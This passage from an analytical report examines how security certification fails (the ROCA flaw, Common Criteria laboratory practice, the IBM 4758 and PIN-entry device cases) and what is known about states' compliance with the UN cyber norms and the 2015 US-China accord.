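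Estonia acted on a warning it received from the researchers themselves on 30 August. The country's Information System Authority (RIA) concluded in its review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), that both the international notification system and the vendors had failed it. One reason was that the notification system was built for incidents that had already done damage, and nobody was known to have exploited the ROCA flaw. Estonia then sent its own, more technical notice to other EU members. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said that Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which also had affected chips, did not understand it well either.

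The repair went better than the warning because the cards could already use a different kind of cryptography, based on elliptic curves, and Estonia had a system for updating them over the internet. From 31 October, all holders of affected cards could update them from home or at a police service point, and a few days later the government blocked the cards that still had the flaw. Across the EU, ENISA's *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2017* (2018) attributes 5 of the year's 13 reported incidents to ROCA and estimates that providers revoked about 18 million digital certificates, the electronic credentials that tie a key to its owner. The agency knew of no successful attacks beyond demonstrations, but a victim might never have noticed one, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a real one.

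ROCA also shows that public records can be poor for this kind of product. The CVE entry at first covered only the security chips inside computers and mostly listed laptop models. It left out smartcards, although most of Infineon's had the same flaw.

### How certified components spread a flaw

When a card is built on a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating the card relies on the chip's certificate instead of evaluating the chip again, and examines whether the card uses the chip as the chip's documents require. This saves a great deal of money and lets a laboratory in one country build on work done in another. But a flaw the first laboratory missed can pass into every product built on the chip without anyone checking for it again.

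Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, measured how far this dependence goes by mapping 2,712 references from one product to another's certificate, across 5,394 certified products. Some references mean that one product reuses part of another, and others only that a product replaced an older version. The researchers labelled 400 references by hand and trained a program to tell the two kinds apart, with an error rate of about one in ten.

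Of the certified smartcards, 62% reused part of another certified product, compared with fewer than 3% of products unrelated to smartcards, such as firewalls and operating systems. The most widely reused component was an Infineon chip containing the ROCA library. Seventy-seven other certified products relied on the chip, directly or through another product.

The paper's headline finding is that a dozen components support at least 10% of all certified products. Its detailed figures support this for smartcards but not for certified products as a whole. The ten components with the widest reach supported 196 others, under 4% of the products in the graph. But among smartcards with a valid certificate, the share that relied on the top ten has stayed above 10% since 2004 and reached 23% by November 2023.

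A product that mentions a chip would not always inherit its flaws, because a card may never use the faulty function. To estimate the risk, the researchers checked by hand how products in fifteen connected clusters used the product that each cluster relied on most. In 69% of the 245 links they labelled, the product contained the whole component, so a critical flaw would probably have spread to it. They left out the largest cluster, of 707 products, because it was too big to check.

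Mutual recognition is only partly to blame for this. Infineon was one of the three largest makers of secure chips, and many countries would have bought its chips without any agreement. Separate national evaluations might also have missed ROCA, because finding it required analyzing a very large number of keys. But recognition removes the chance that a second laboratory, starting afresh, would catch what the first one missed. In return, the certificates partly show which products share a component, information that buyers of uncertified products usually lack. For ROCA, the *sec-certs* program linked 16 certificates directly to the CVE entry and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

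The German and Dutch certification schemes try to limit the danger by requiring the oldest certificate in such a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that only 1% of Dutch smartcard certificates relied on a component certificate older than that, compared with 19% of French and 23% of German ones. The French share fell to 4% for certificates issued since 2020, while Germany showed no such improvement. Some re-evaluations may not have been published, and the researchers could not clearly explain the differences. Other governments recognise certificates from all three countries on the same terms, although a German card was much more likely than a Dutch one to rely on an old evaluation of its chip.

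## What laboratories and independent testers found inside certification

Vulnerability records show that some certified products had serious flaws, but not how the laboratories missed them. The best evidence on that comes from people who have worked on evaluations and researchers who took approved equipment apart.

### A former evaluator's account

Patel sorted the failures that recur in Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes, from the first draft of the Security Target to the years after the certificate. Five of them mainly cost the vendor time and money:

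- The product lacks something its Protection Profile requires, such as local storage for its security log.
- The product doesn't do what its Security Target claims. A vendor may list twelve sets of encryption methods when the device offers nine, often because someone copied the list from an earlier version.
- The records don't support the verdict. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, for example, the captured traffic shows that the connection closed but not why.
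- The vendor can't back up its claims about cryptography, because another company wrote the software library or made the chip that supplies random numbers.
- The vendor's manual doesn't lead to the configuration that the laboratory is supposed to test. Evaluators who follow it sometimes end up having to reset the device and start again.

The other four classes matter more to buyers, because they can lead buyers to infer more from a certificate than the laboratory established. The vendor may exclude important functions from the evaluation, the tests may barely cover functions that are hard to test, the search for vulnerabilities may be shallow, and the product may change while its certificate stays the same.

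Patel's experience comes from a single laboratory, and he does not estimate how often any of these failures occur. Public documents support his claims about excluded functions, vulnerability searches and patching, but his account of uneven testing rests mainly on his own experience. He takes all his named examples from published sources because of confidentiality.

### Functions that nobody evaluated

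Patel traces badly drawn boundaries to decisions vendors make before the laboratory starts work. Marketing departments want to certify as much as possible, while some consultants look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. *Certification and Evaluation*, a 2009 critique by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria, gives the example of Microsoft's Windows NT. Its certificate applied only to computers without disks, which were useful for little more than connecting to a server.

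The IBM 4758 shows how much an uncertified part can matter. Banks used this small, tamper-resistant computer to guard their cryptographic keys. It was the first product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment that is separate from the Common Criteria. Anyone who tried to open it had to get past a protective mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the certificate did not cover the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains a flaw in that software.

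The module used triple-DES, an encryption method whose 112-bit keys consist of two 56-bit halves. Triple-DES encrypts a message with the left half, decrypts the result with the right half, and encrypts it again with the left. If the two halves are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption, leaving only the older DES method, which an attacker can break by trying every possible key. The software allowed these weak keys for compatibility with older systems, but it blocked the release of a strong key encrypted under a weak one.

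An attacker could get round this rule by having the module create two weak keys and finding both by trial and error, which took two days in 2001. The software did not tie the halves of a key together, so the attacker could join half of one weak key to half of the other. The module accepted the result as a strong key and would encrypt the bank's other keys under it. Because the attacker knew both halves, they could decrypt all the bank's keys encrypted this way.

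Nobody had broken the certified hardware, so the certificate was still accurate. But according to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not realised that it covered only the hardware.

The American scheme responds to such problems by requiring exact conformance to Protection Profiles, so vendors cannot choose the boundary themselves. In *Exact Conformance*, Arnold and Compton (2013) told a Common Criteria conference that the scheme no longer accepted requirements chosen by vendors or claims for features beyond the profile. The profile must also cover the main purpose for which vendors market the product, according to *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, a guide by the testing laboratory atsec. For example, a vendor could not certify a firewall without its packet filter. Other countries recognise certificates issued on these terms, as Common Criteria's *CC and CEM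 addenda* (2021) confirms.

The drawback of exact conformance is that any gap in a profile affects every product certified against it. Anderson and Fuloria describe a similar problem with high-security locks. American standards required a lock to resist picking for a set time, but did not cover "bumping", in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump out of the way. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to bump. Anderson and Fuloria blame vendors, who in effect wrote the standards and tested for threats they could already handle.

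### Uneven tests

The laboratory runs every test a Protection Profile prescribes, but Patel found that these tests exercised some functions much more thoroughly than others. The evaluator can connect to a device acting as a server from a laboratory computer and vary every detail of the connection, but when the device has to start the connection itself, the evaluator can do only what the device's controls allow. Patel sometimes had to copy his test tools onto the device and run them there.

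Some requirements concern failures that an evaluator can't easily cause. For example, a device may have to refuse to start if its self-test fails, but a working device passes its self-test. The vendor may then supply a modified version that fails on command, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from what customers buy. Laboratories also test requirements one at a time, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact. The certificate shows none of this, because it records only that the product passed each requirement.

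Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, found related gaps in the Common Criteria standard. They wrote out the argument from the evidence the standard requires to the conclusion that a product is secure, and looked for missing steps. They found 121 problems, 60 of them involving missing or inadequate evidence. For example, the standard does not require measuring how much of a program's code the tests run. From EAL3 upwards, the tests must cover every subsystem in the design, but a test can use a subsystem without running most of its code. The main standard for aircraft software requires tests to run every statement, even in some less critical programs.

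These gaps may be smaller in practice, because Graydon and Kelly did not analyze the separate manual on how evaluators should apply the standard, and a good laboratory can do more than the minimum. Graydon, who carried out the analysis, also had no particular expertise in software security.

### The search for vulnerabilities

In a "vulnerability analysis" under the American profiles, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws that might affect the product, then tests whether they do. It imitates an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. A buyer who sees the term may imagine a more demanding test, in which skilled attackers spend weeks trying to break the product.

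Patel thinks this search reliably catches known flaws if the vendor is honest about the product's components. If a vendor doesn't mention that its firewall contains an old encryption library, the evaluator won't know to look up that library's flaws. Deeper evaluations have limits too, as the ROCA flaw showed. A test plan can specify which sources to search, but nobody can write a procedure that is sure to find an unknown flaw. The depth of the search therefore depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel acknowledges that this part of the process is the furthest from his own work.

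The American scheme has reduced evaluators' discretion. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* describes a May 2025 policy that specifies which vulnerabilities keep a product off the scheme's approved list and makes some search terms mandatory. This should make evaluators' searches more consistent, but the searches still cover only published flaws.

### Patching a certified product

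Because a certificate covers only one version of a product, customers must choose between installing a security patch, which leaves them with an uncertified version, and keeping the certified version with its known flaw. In the United States, this matters most for national security systems, because agencies must buy certified products for them. Patel argues that the procedures for extending a certificate to a minor update are too slow. Attackers may already be using a flaw while the vendor waits for approval of the fix.

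A customer can also take a device out of its certified configuration without changing the version. An administrator might switch on an old encryption method so that one outdated computer can connect, then leave it on. Nobody is responsible for checking for such changes. Patel suggests that every device should have a command that reports whether it is in its certified configuration, similar to the indicators that cryptographic modules have had for years. The command would reveal the problem, but the administrator would still have to choose between installing a patch and staying certified.

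Patel thinks better preparation by vendors could prevent seven of the nine kinds of failure. He attributes the other two, the limited vulnerability search and the fixed certificate, to the evaluation model. The model fits even less well when a vendor updates its software every day, because the certified version may be long out of date by the time the certificate arrives. Governments could certify the vendor's process for producing updates, or only a small core of the software that rarely changes, but no scheme has a workable version of either. Products with machine-learning components are also difficult to certify because their behaviour is learned, so a profile can't list it as functions for the laboratory to check one by one.

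### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

Anderson and Fuloria think the deeper problem is economic. They start from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which a town has 100 used cars for sale. Half are good and worth $2,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000, but buyers can't tell them apart. If buyers offer the average of $1,500, the owners of good cars won't sell. The price falls towards $1,000, and almost all the cars left on the market are bad. Buyers of security products also find it hard to judge quality, so a vendor that spends more on security may get nothing for it.

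A certificate can solve this problem only if it is cheaper for a good vendor to obtain than for a bad one. Otherwise bad vendors have at least as much reason to buy it. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, which found that websites carrying a seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen ones. This is the opposite of the invented router example earlier, in which careful companies were more likely to get certified.

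Under the Orange Book, US government engineers did the evaluations. A vendor needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated, and an evaluation often took two or three years. The Common Criteria opened the work to commercial laboratories, which the vendor chooses and pays. This allowed many more evaluations, but it gives vendors a reason to pick a lenient laboratory and laboratories a reason to be lenient. Anderson and Fuloria call the result a race to the bottom. Mutual recognition could make the problem worse, since a vendor can look for a lenient laboratory in any country that issues certificates.

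Their main international example concerns digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers have been driving. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that a French proposal for these devices was insecure and would favour French suppliers. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could have challenged the work of a laboratory it had licensed, which would have undermined confidence in its own scheme, but it let the French win the argument in Brussels.

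If this account is right, a government may have reasons to defend a poor evaluation that are unrelated to its quality. But Anderson and Fuloria cite only Anderson's own textbook for the story, and the British and French officials involved might tell it differently.

### PIN-entry devices and the Common Criteria name

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two of the most widely used PIN-entry devices in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. The devices sent each customer's PIN to the card's chip unencrypted, because British banks had chosen a cheaper type of card that could not decrypt it. The card's details travelled over the same line. Anyone who could read the data on that line could copy the card's magnetic strip and withdraw money from cash machines that still accepted strips.

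Both devices protected the bank's own keys fairly well, but neither protected this line. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for extra cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's inner wall and hooked it onto the line, leaving no marks on the outside. They drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the Dione and inserted a needle. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and recorded a BBC journalist's card details and PIN.

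Visa had approved both devices. Its rules gave manufacturers several ways to qualify, such as making it cost more than $25,000 to insert a PIN-stealing bug, but neither device qualified under any of them. Only the Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a "Common Criteria" evaluation.

A licensed laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico against a Protection Profile that APACS had published, but no government body had reviewed the laboratory's work or issued a certificate. APACS kept the report secret and refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the national scheme, told the researchers that the device was "evaluated", not "certified", and that certified products must have public reports. It did not object to the banks' use of the word "evaluated". The official list of certified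 products contained no PIN-entry devices at the time.

Patel uses the Ingenico case as the standard example of a shallow vulnerability analysis and calls the device certified, though it was certified only in the sense that Visa approved it. The case is better evidence that an organisation could use the Common Criteria name without involving the government. It also reflects badly on the laboratory, which passed a device that clearly failed the profile. GCHQ maintained that government involvement in every certified evaluation prevents a race to the bottom, and the case does not contradict that, because the government was not involved.

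A government reviewer might not have caught the flaw either. The researchers doubted that any small, cheap device could meet the profile, because a criminal might slip a thin circuit into the card slot and read the same line. They had not built such a circuit, but if they were right, the mistake began with the profile.

Cardholders bore much of the risk. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks have cited certification in disputes with customers over withdrawals, often without disclosing the reports. A customer's expert then can't find out what the laboratory tested. The rule requiring public reports for certified products partly solves this, but it did not apply to the Ingenico.

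### Whether laboratories lose their licences

A government can discourage poor work by withdrawing a laboratory's licence. In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, even after flaws were found in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012, and added that strict laboratories complained of losing business. Anderson co-wrote both papers and the PIN-entry study, so the three are not independent sources, and neither paper describes a systematic search for withdrawn licences.

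American rules have become stricter since then, at least on paper. NIST (2008) already required a laboratory to prove its competence again if a product failed two government reviews. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018) introduced penalty points modelled on those for drivers. A laboratory gets one point for poor project management, three for faults such as an incomplete report, and five for a security-related error or an inaccurate description of a product. If it reaches twelve points within a two-year accreditation period, NIST suspends its accreditation for Common Criteria testing. The system was still in force in April 2025, according to NIST's web page *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), which was last updated that month.

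No suspension under this system appears to have been made public, so the critics' statement may still be true. But the bulletin does not require anyone to publish the points, so an outsider could easily miss a suspension. The points also address only part of the criticism, because they penalise faults that government reviewers find during an evaluation, not vulnerabilities that emerge years later. They also expire at the end of each two-year period.

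Drimer and colleagues proposed a harsher remedy for products on which the public has to rely. The certifying body would pay anyone who found a vulnerability in a certified product $10,000 if it had been evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 if at EAL4, so careless laboratories would cost their own regulator money. The payments would also encourage outside testing, which was rare. More than 200 types of PIN-entry device had been on sale in Europe, and the researchers believed theirs was the first open evaluation of any. Shopkeepers were afraid to help them in case their banks retaliated.

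### What the cost of an evaluation buys

Certification has remained slow and expensive, even if laboratories compete to be easy. Patel, citing the *sec-certs* study, reports that it takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is close to a 2007 estimate of two years and $250,000, which Jackson, in *The Common Criteria*, reports from a paper by Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a vendor. Smith also found that 49% of the vendors taking part since 2002 seemed to have dropped out, even after allowing for mergers and business failures.

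However, a high price does not prove close scrutiny. According to Patel, much of the time goes on rewriting documents and repeating tests after the vendor changes the product. Smith still believed that evaluations make products more secure, though Jackson's article gives no measurements to support this.

In Patel's examples, laboratories catch devices that accept outdated protocols or invalid digital credentials, contrary to the vendor's claims. The vendor can sometimes resolve the problem by amending the Security Target, which corrects the claim but leaves the device unchanged. Under exact conformance, a vendor can't drop a mandatory requirement, so it normally has to fix the product or give up the certificate.

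## Whether states follow the UN cyber norms

Outsiders cannot inspect a government's hacking units the way a laboratory can take apart a certified firewall. The public evidence on whether states follow the UN cyber norms comes mostly from detected attacks and from laws and statements that governments chose to publish.

### How the eleven norms came about

The UN negotiations began in 1998 with a Russian proposal for a binding agreement. James Lewis, who later advised the experts who wrote the norms, argues in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that Russia lagged far behind the United States in the technology and wanted to limit American military use of it. After the proposal failed, Russia suggested a Group of Governmental Experts, a small panel of officials from selected countries. The UN convened the first group in 2004, but it failed to reach agreement because the United States objected. The fourth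 group had members from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, and agreed on the eleven norms in June 2015.

Three of the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) are restraints. A state should not:

- knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for cyber acts that violate international law;
- carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that damages or impairs critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, in breach of its obligations under international law;
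- harm the systems of another state's CERTs, or use its own CERTs for malicious activity abroad.

The other eight are mostly positive duties. States should cooperate on security, consider all relevant information about an incident, help each other against criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own critical infrastructure, respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack, take reasonable steps to keep the IT supply chain trustworthy, and encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities.

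Because the norms are voluntary, ignoring one does not in itself break the law. The 2015 report also states that norms do not limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. An attack may still violate the UN Charter or another binding rule, but the victim's legal case then rests on that rule, not the norm.

The UN adopts a text by consensus only if no participant objects, so the wording has to allow whatever each of them intends to keep doing. The General Assembly welcomed the 2015 report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. Cuba and Iran have since questioned the legitimacy of norms that so few states negotiated. But Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, found no state on record explicitly opposing the norms in the 2021–2025 working group, which was open to every UN member.

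A government can also agree to a norm without all of its agencies accepting it. Devanny (2025) points out in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* that diplomats negotiate the texts while military and intelligence agencies defend their own interests inside government or carry on as before.

### Espionage, preparation and damage

Suppose foreign hackers break into a water company's network, copy plans of its pumping stations, and leave themselves a hidden way back into the pump controls. A year later they use it to switch off the pumps. The norm on critical infrastructure covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it, so only the shutdown clearly falls under the norm.

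Copying the plans is espionage, which damages nothing. Lewis reports that UN negotiators routinely leave espionage out because the major powers refuse to discuss it, and that both law and practice accept spying by states. Keeping access to the controls is preparation for an attack. It is far more dangerous than copying a document, but it doesn't impair the water supply either. The company can't easily tell the two apart, because a spy and a saboteur need much the same access.

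On 27 June 2017, two years after the experts' chair submitted their report, attackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The malware spread by itself through each network it reached, scrambled the computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the data if victims paid. NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks and ministries, Kyiv's main airport and the radiation monitoring at Chernobyl, as well as multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

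In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several other governments blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denied responsibility.

If the attribution to Russia is right, NotPetya is about as clear a breach of the infrastructure norm as the public record contains. Russia could still dispute the breach on two grounds. First, the norm refers to intentional damage, and Britain and the United States both called the attack reckless, which is not the same as intentional, although the phrase "otherwise impairs" may cover unintended harm. Second, the activity must also be contrary to international law, and the accusers were vague about which rule Russia had broken. Britain said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later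 its attorney general argued that sovereignty by itself does not create a specific prohibition on cyber operations.

**Volt Typhoon** is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group that the company exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and in some cases had kept access for at least five years. The hackers relied on stolen passwords and on administrative tools already installed on the machines, so their activity looked much like that of ordinary employees.

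The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for espionage. China denied involvement. There is no public evidence that the group has disrupted a service, so on a literal reading it has not breached the norm.

A government could still argue that the intrusions were irresponsible under the wider framework. In its guidance on the norms, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) encourages states to avoid cyber activities that can threaten international peace. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force, but it is hard to call an intrusion a threat when the intruder hopes to keep it secret from the victim.

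Lewis proposes a new norm against placing malware on another country's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. This norm would be largely unnecessary if the 2015 wording clearly covered such preparation. His wording might not cover Volt Typhoon either, because the group used so little malware. A rule against keeping access would cover more, but it would also prohibit much of the espionage that the major powers want to protect.

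The norm on territory is also hard to apply, because it covers only what a state "knowingly" allows. According to the 2021 United Nations guidance, a state that learns of wrongful activity on its territory should take reasonable steps to end it, but need not monitor all activity there. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Ukraine accused Russia of giving ransomware gangs a permissive environment, and Russia called Ukraine the world's largest haven for online fraudsters. Each was accusing the other of failing to act. To judge these accusations, an outsider would need to know what each government knew and what it could have done.

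### Positive duties and the European Union's record

A government that fulfils a positive duty usually leaves evidence, such as a law or a new agency. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026), a study from the think tank Interface, uses such evidence to examine how the European Union implements the norms. It lists activities that would serve each norm's aims and looks for matching EU laws, policies and institutions. For example, the activities for the norm on considering all relevant information about an incident include setting up national CERTs, requiring organisations to report incidents, and agreeing on how to name culprits.

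Pawlak identified 55 activities through which the EU implements the norms internally. Implementation was strongest where legislation created duties and gave an authority the power to enforce them. Critical infrastructure protection was one of the best-covered areas. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, requires every member state to have a CERT and important organisations in 18 sectors to report significant incidents.

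The study found that the EU had done less to put the restraints into practice, partly because the study covers only EU-level measures. Member states control their own intelligence services and armed forces, so a French or Dutch rule about which foreign networks the military may enter would not appear in the study.

The study gives good evidence that the EU does many of the things the norms recommend, but weaker evidence that it does them because of the norms. Pawlak counts a measure if its content fits a norm's aims, whatever the reason for adopting it, and finds that EU measures rarely mention the UN framework. The European Commission proposed the forerunner of NIS2 in 2013, two years before the norms existed. Pawlak acknowledges that states sometimes project what they already do at home onto the international level. The EU would probably have most of these laws even if the experts had failed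 to agree in 2015, because it had its own reasons to protect hospitals and power grids.

The UN's influence is easier to see in European diplomacy. A 2024 EU declaration on international law in cyberspace reaffirms the UN framework, as do many of the EU's statements condemning cyberattacks. The study does not measure whether this influence made any network more secure.

Governments also have political reasons to publish such lists. Pawlak notes that documenting what states already do can help counter the argument, made by Russia and others, that the existing norms lack practical relevance. The EU presented its own overview to the UN in the same month. Russia has published a review, cited by Kastelic, of how its own legislation complies with the norms, even though other governments hold it responsible for NotPetya.

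States have also helped each other. Tonga told the July meeting that partners had responded swiftly after ransomware encrypted its national health information system in 2025, and it described their help as an example of the norms in practice. They may well have helped anyway, since Australia and New Zealand had assisted their Pacific neighbours in emergencies long before the norms were adopted in 2015.

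The norm on vulnerabilities says states should "encourage" responsible reporting, which doesn't plainly oblige an intelligence agency to report the flaws it finds itself. The 2021 guidance suggests only that states could consider setting up rules for deciding whether to report them. NotPetya, for example, spread partly through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly known about and exploited for years, until someone leaked its tool. Microsoft released a fix only in March 2017.

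### Whether accusations make the norms matter

Devanny thinks the norms have achieved little. At best, he writes, they are obvious statements of prudent behaviour, and at worst they "can appear so routinely flouted" that they undermine confidence in the whole process. He notes that cybercrime has grown since states agreed not to harbour it, and that the problem of hackers' preparations inside foreign infrastructure also seems to have worsened. Publicly naming the states responsible does not seem to deter them. He considers help for poorer countries' defences the main achievement of cyber diplomacy, but the United States and Britain are cutting their spending on that help.

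Devanny is right about the lack of consequences, but the trends he cites don't show whether the norms had any effect. Cybercrime might have grown even faster without them. Infiltrating infrastructure to prepare for an attack is a breach only if the norm covers preparation, which is doubtful. Devanny also lists the protection of CERTs among the flouted norms, but he gives no example of a state attacking one.

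The main argument for the norms is that states can use them in public accusations. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that each accusation signals that certain conduct is unacceptable, and that repeated accusations can gradually turn the signal into an international practice. Its main case is Iran's July 2022 cyberattack, which disrupted the Albanian government's online services.

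Albania blamed Iran that September and broke off diplomatic relations. The White House condemned the attack and cited the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. The norm gave an ally a reason to object, but it evidently did not stop the attacker. Within days, another cyberattack, which Albania also blamed on Iran, hit the system that its police used at border crossings.

The same article analyses official attributions from 2000 to 2023 in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database compiled from public sources. These data show which governments have accused which others, and when. They don't reliably show how often states breach the norms, because they include only attacks that a victim detected, traced to a state and chose to attribute publicly. Western governments have made it their policy in recent years to attribute attacks publicly, while others may lack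 the technical ability to trace them or may prefer to complain in private.

Two hypothetical states each carry out twenty attacks. The first attacks countries that publicly name the culprit half the time, and the second attacks countries that do so one time in ten. The database would show ten attributions against the first state and two against the second. If the second group of countries began naming culprits as often as the first group, the second state would appear to have become five times as aggressive, even if it still carried out twenty attacks.

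According to Pawlak, all 27 EU members must agree before the EU as a whole can attribute an attack, so a single reluctant government can block a well-supported accusation. A change in the number of EU attributions may therefore reflect politics among member governments as much as the conduct of Russia or China.

### The permanent UN forum

Since 2026, states have discussed the norms in a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which replaced a series of temporary groups. It held its first organisational session on 30–31 March and its first substantive session on 20–24 July. The forum's two thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. One deals with specific security challenges, such as attacks on infrastructure, and the other with helping states build their defences.

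The Global Mechanism also works by consensus, and its members disagreed even about how to choose the leaders of its thematic groups. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, wanted to appoint them herself. Russia, China, Iran and Belarus insisted that the appointments require every member's agreement. The EU, the United States and Australia backed López, and she had made the appointments by July.

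The older dispute is over whether to add new norms or implement the existing ones. By Kastelic's count, delegations in the previous working group spoke about norms more than 800 times over eleven sessions without agreeing on any new ones.

Russia still wants legally binding agreements, and its delegation particularly emphasized them in July, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Cuba called for a binding instrument with permanent monitoring, arguing that voluntary norms depend on political will and that rising attacks show they are not enough. Iran wanted a structured process for writing more voluntary norms, and China proposed new ones on subjects including data security and frontier AI models.

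The EU, the Pacific island states, Japan, South Korea and Israel wanted states to carry out the existing norms first. Kiribati, with about 220,000 people, said it lacked the diplomats and the time to reopen what states had already agreed. Ukraine responded to the case for a treaty by pointing out that Russia violates the UN Charter, which is legally binding. Brazil and South Africa saw room for both approaches.

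Ukraine's argument shows that binding law doesn't guarantee compliance, but a treaty could still define terms such as "critical infrastructure", which each state now defines for itself, and create a duty to answer questions about an incident. The treaty's supporters have a credibility problem, since they include Russia, which several governments blame for the worst breach of the existing norms. Its opponents don't offer to give up much either. Lewis, in his RUSI article, says that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and that some Western governments were content with a deadlock that left them free to act.

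### What outsiders can establish

At the July session, Vanuatu asked how anyone would know whether states were meeting their commitments. Cuba proposed monitoring under a treaty, while the Netherlands suggested voluntary self-reporting. The members have agreed on neither, and the forum's task is to hold discussions, not to investigate incidents.

Self-reporting has started slowly. According to Pawlak, only Czechia had published its answers to a UN survey on implementing the norms before the July session, and Canada then announced that it had published its own. The previous working group also drafted a checklist of practical steps, which Lewis considers undemanding because it requires such things as acknowledging receipt of a message. Reports like these can show that a country has a CERT and someone to answer requests for help, but they would not reveal a secret order to break into a foreign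 power grid.

Lewis thinks a cyber equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. Nuclear inspectors can visit a known site and weigh the material there, but cyber inspectors would be looking for code and stolen passwords. A government can copy or delete these in seconds, and no intelligence agency would willingly show them to a foreigner.

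He considers the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit the spread of missiles, a more realistic model. Its members share intelligence to check on one another, and he reports very few violations. But those members broadly agree about the danger. The leading cyber powers are one another's main targets, so each has reason to doubt intelligence from the others.

Without an independent investigator, the public has to rely on accusers who decide how much evidence to release. That evidence can still be strong. Private security companies in several countries independently examined NotPetya's code, although the link to particular Russian officers depends more on what Western governments know. The 2021 guidance says that accusations should be substantiated, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. However, no UN body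 decides whether an accuser has met that standard.

Researchers can therefore establish some breaches with reasonable confidence, but they would need unusual evidence to show that a norm restrained a state, such as minutes recording that officials cancelled an attack and gave the norm as their reason. Narrower promises are easier to study. The 2015 accord between the United States and China, for example, covered one kind of hacking between two states, so researchers could at least count the intrusions before and after it.

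## Two agreements whose effects were measured

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to benefit its own companies. Like the UN norms, the promise was voluntary, but American security companies were already tracking such hacking month by month. Researchers have also measured the effects of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a binding treaty whose members outlaw computer crime and help one another's police investigate it.

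### What the United States and China agreed

The American government had complained for years that Chinese state hackers stole designs and trade secrets for Chinese companies. It considered spying for national security acceptable, but not spying for commercial gain. According to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021), Xi was the first Chinese leader to recognise this distinction. The two presidents did not define the boundary between the two, which is hard to draw. Satellite plans, for example, are useful to both an air force and a manufacturer.

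China made a similar deal with Britain a month later. In November 2015, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted almost the same wording.

### What FireEye counted

The main evidence on the accord is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American company that guards corporate networks and investigates break-ins. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

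The report shows the monthly figures only on a graph. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, gives 60 for February 2013 and fewer than 10 for May 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) gives a peak of just over 70 in September 2013 and 10 by the beginning of September 2015. Most of the decline had therefore happened before the two presidents met. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the accord.

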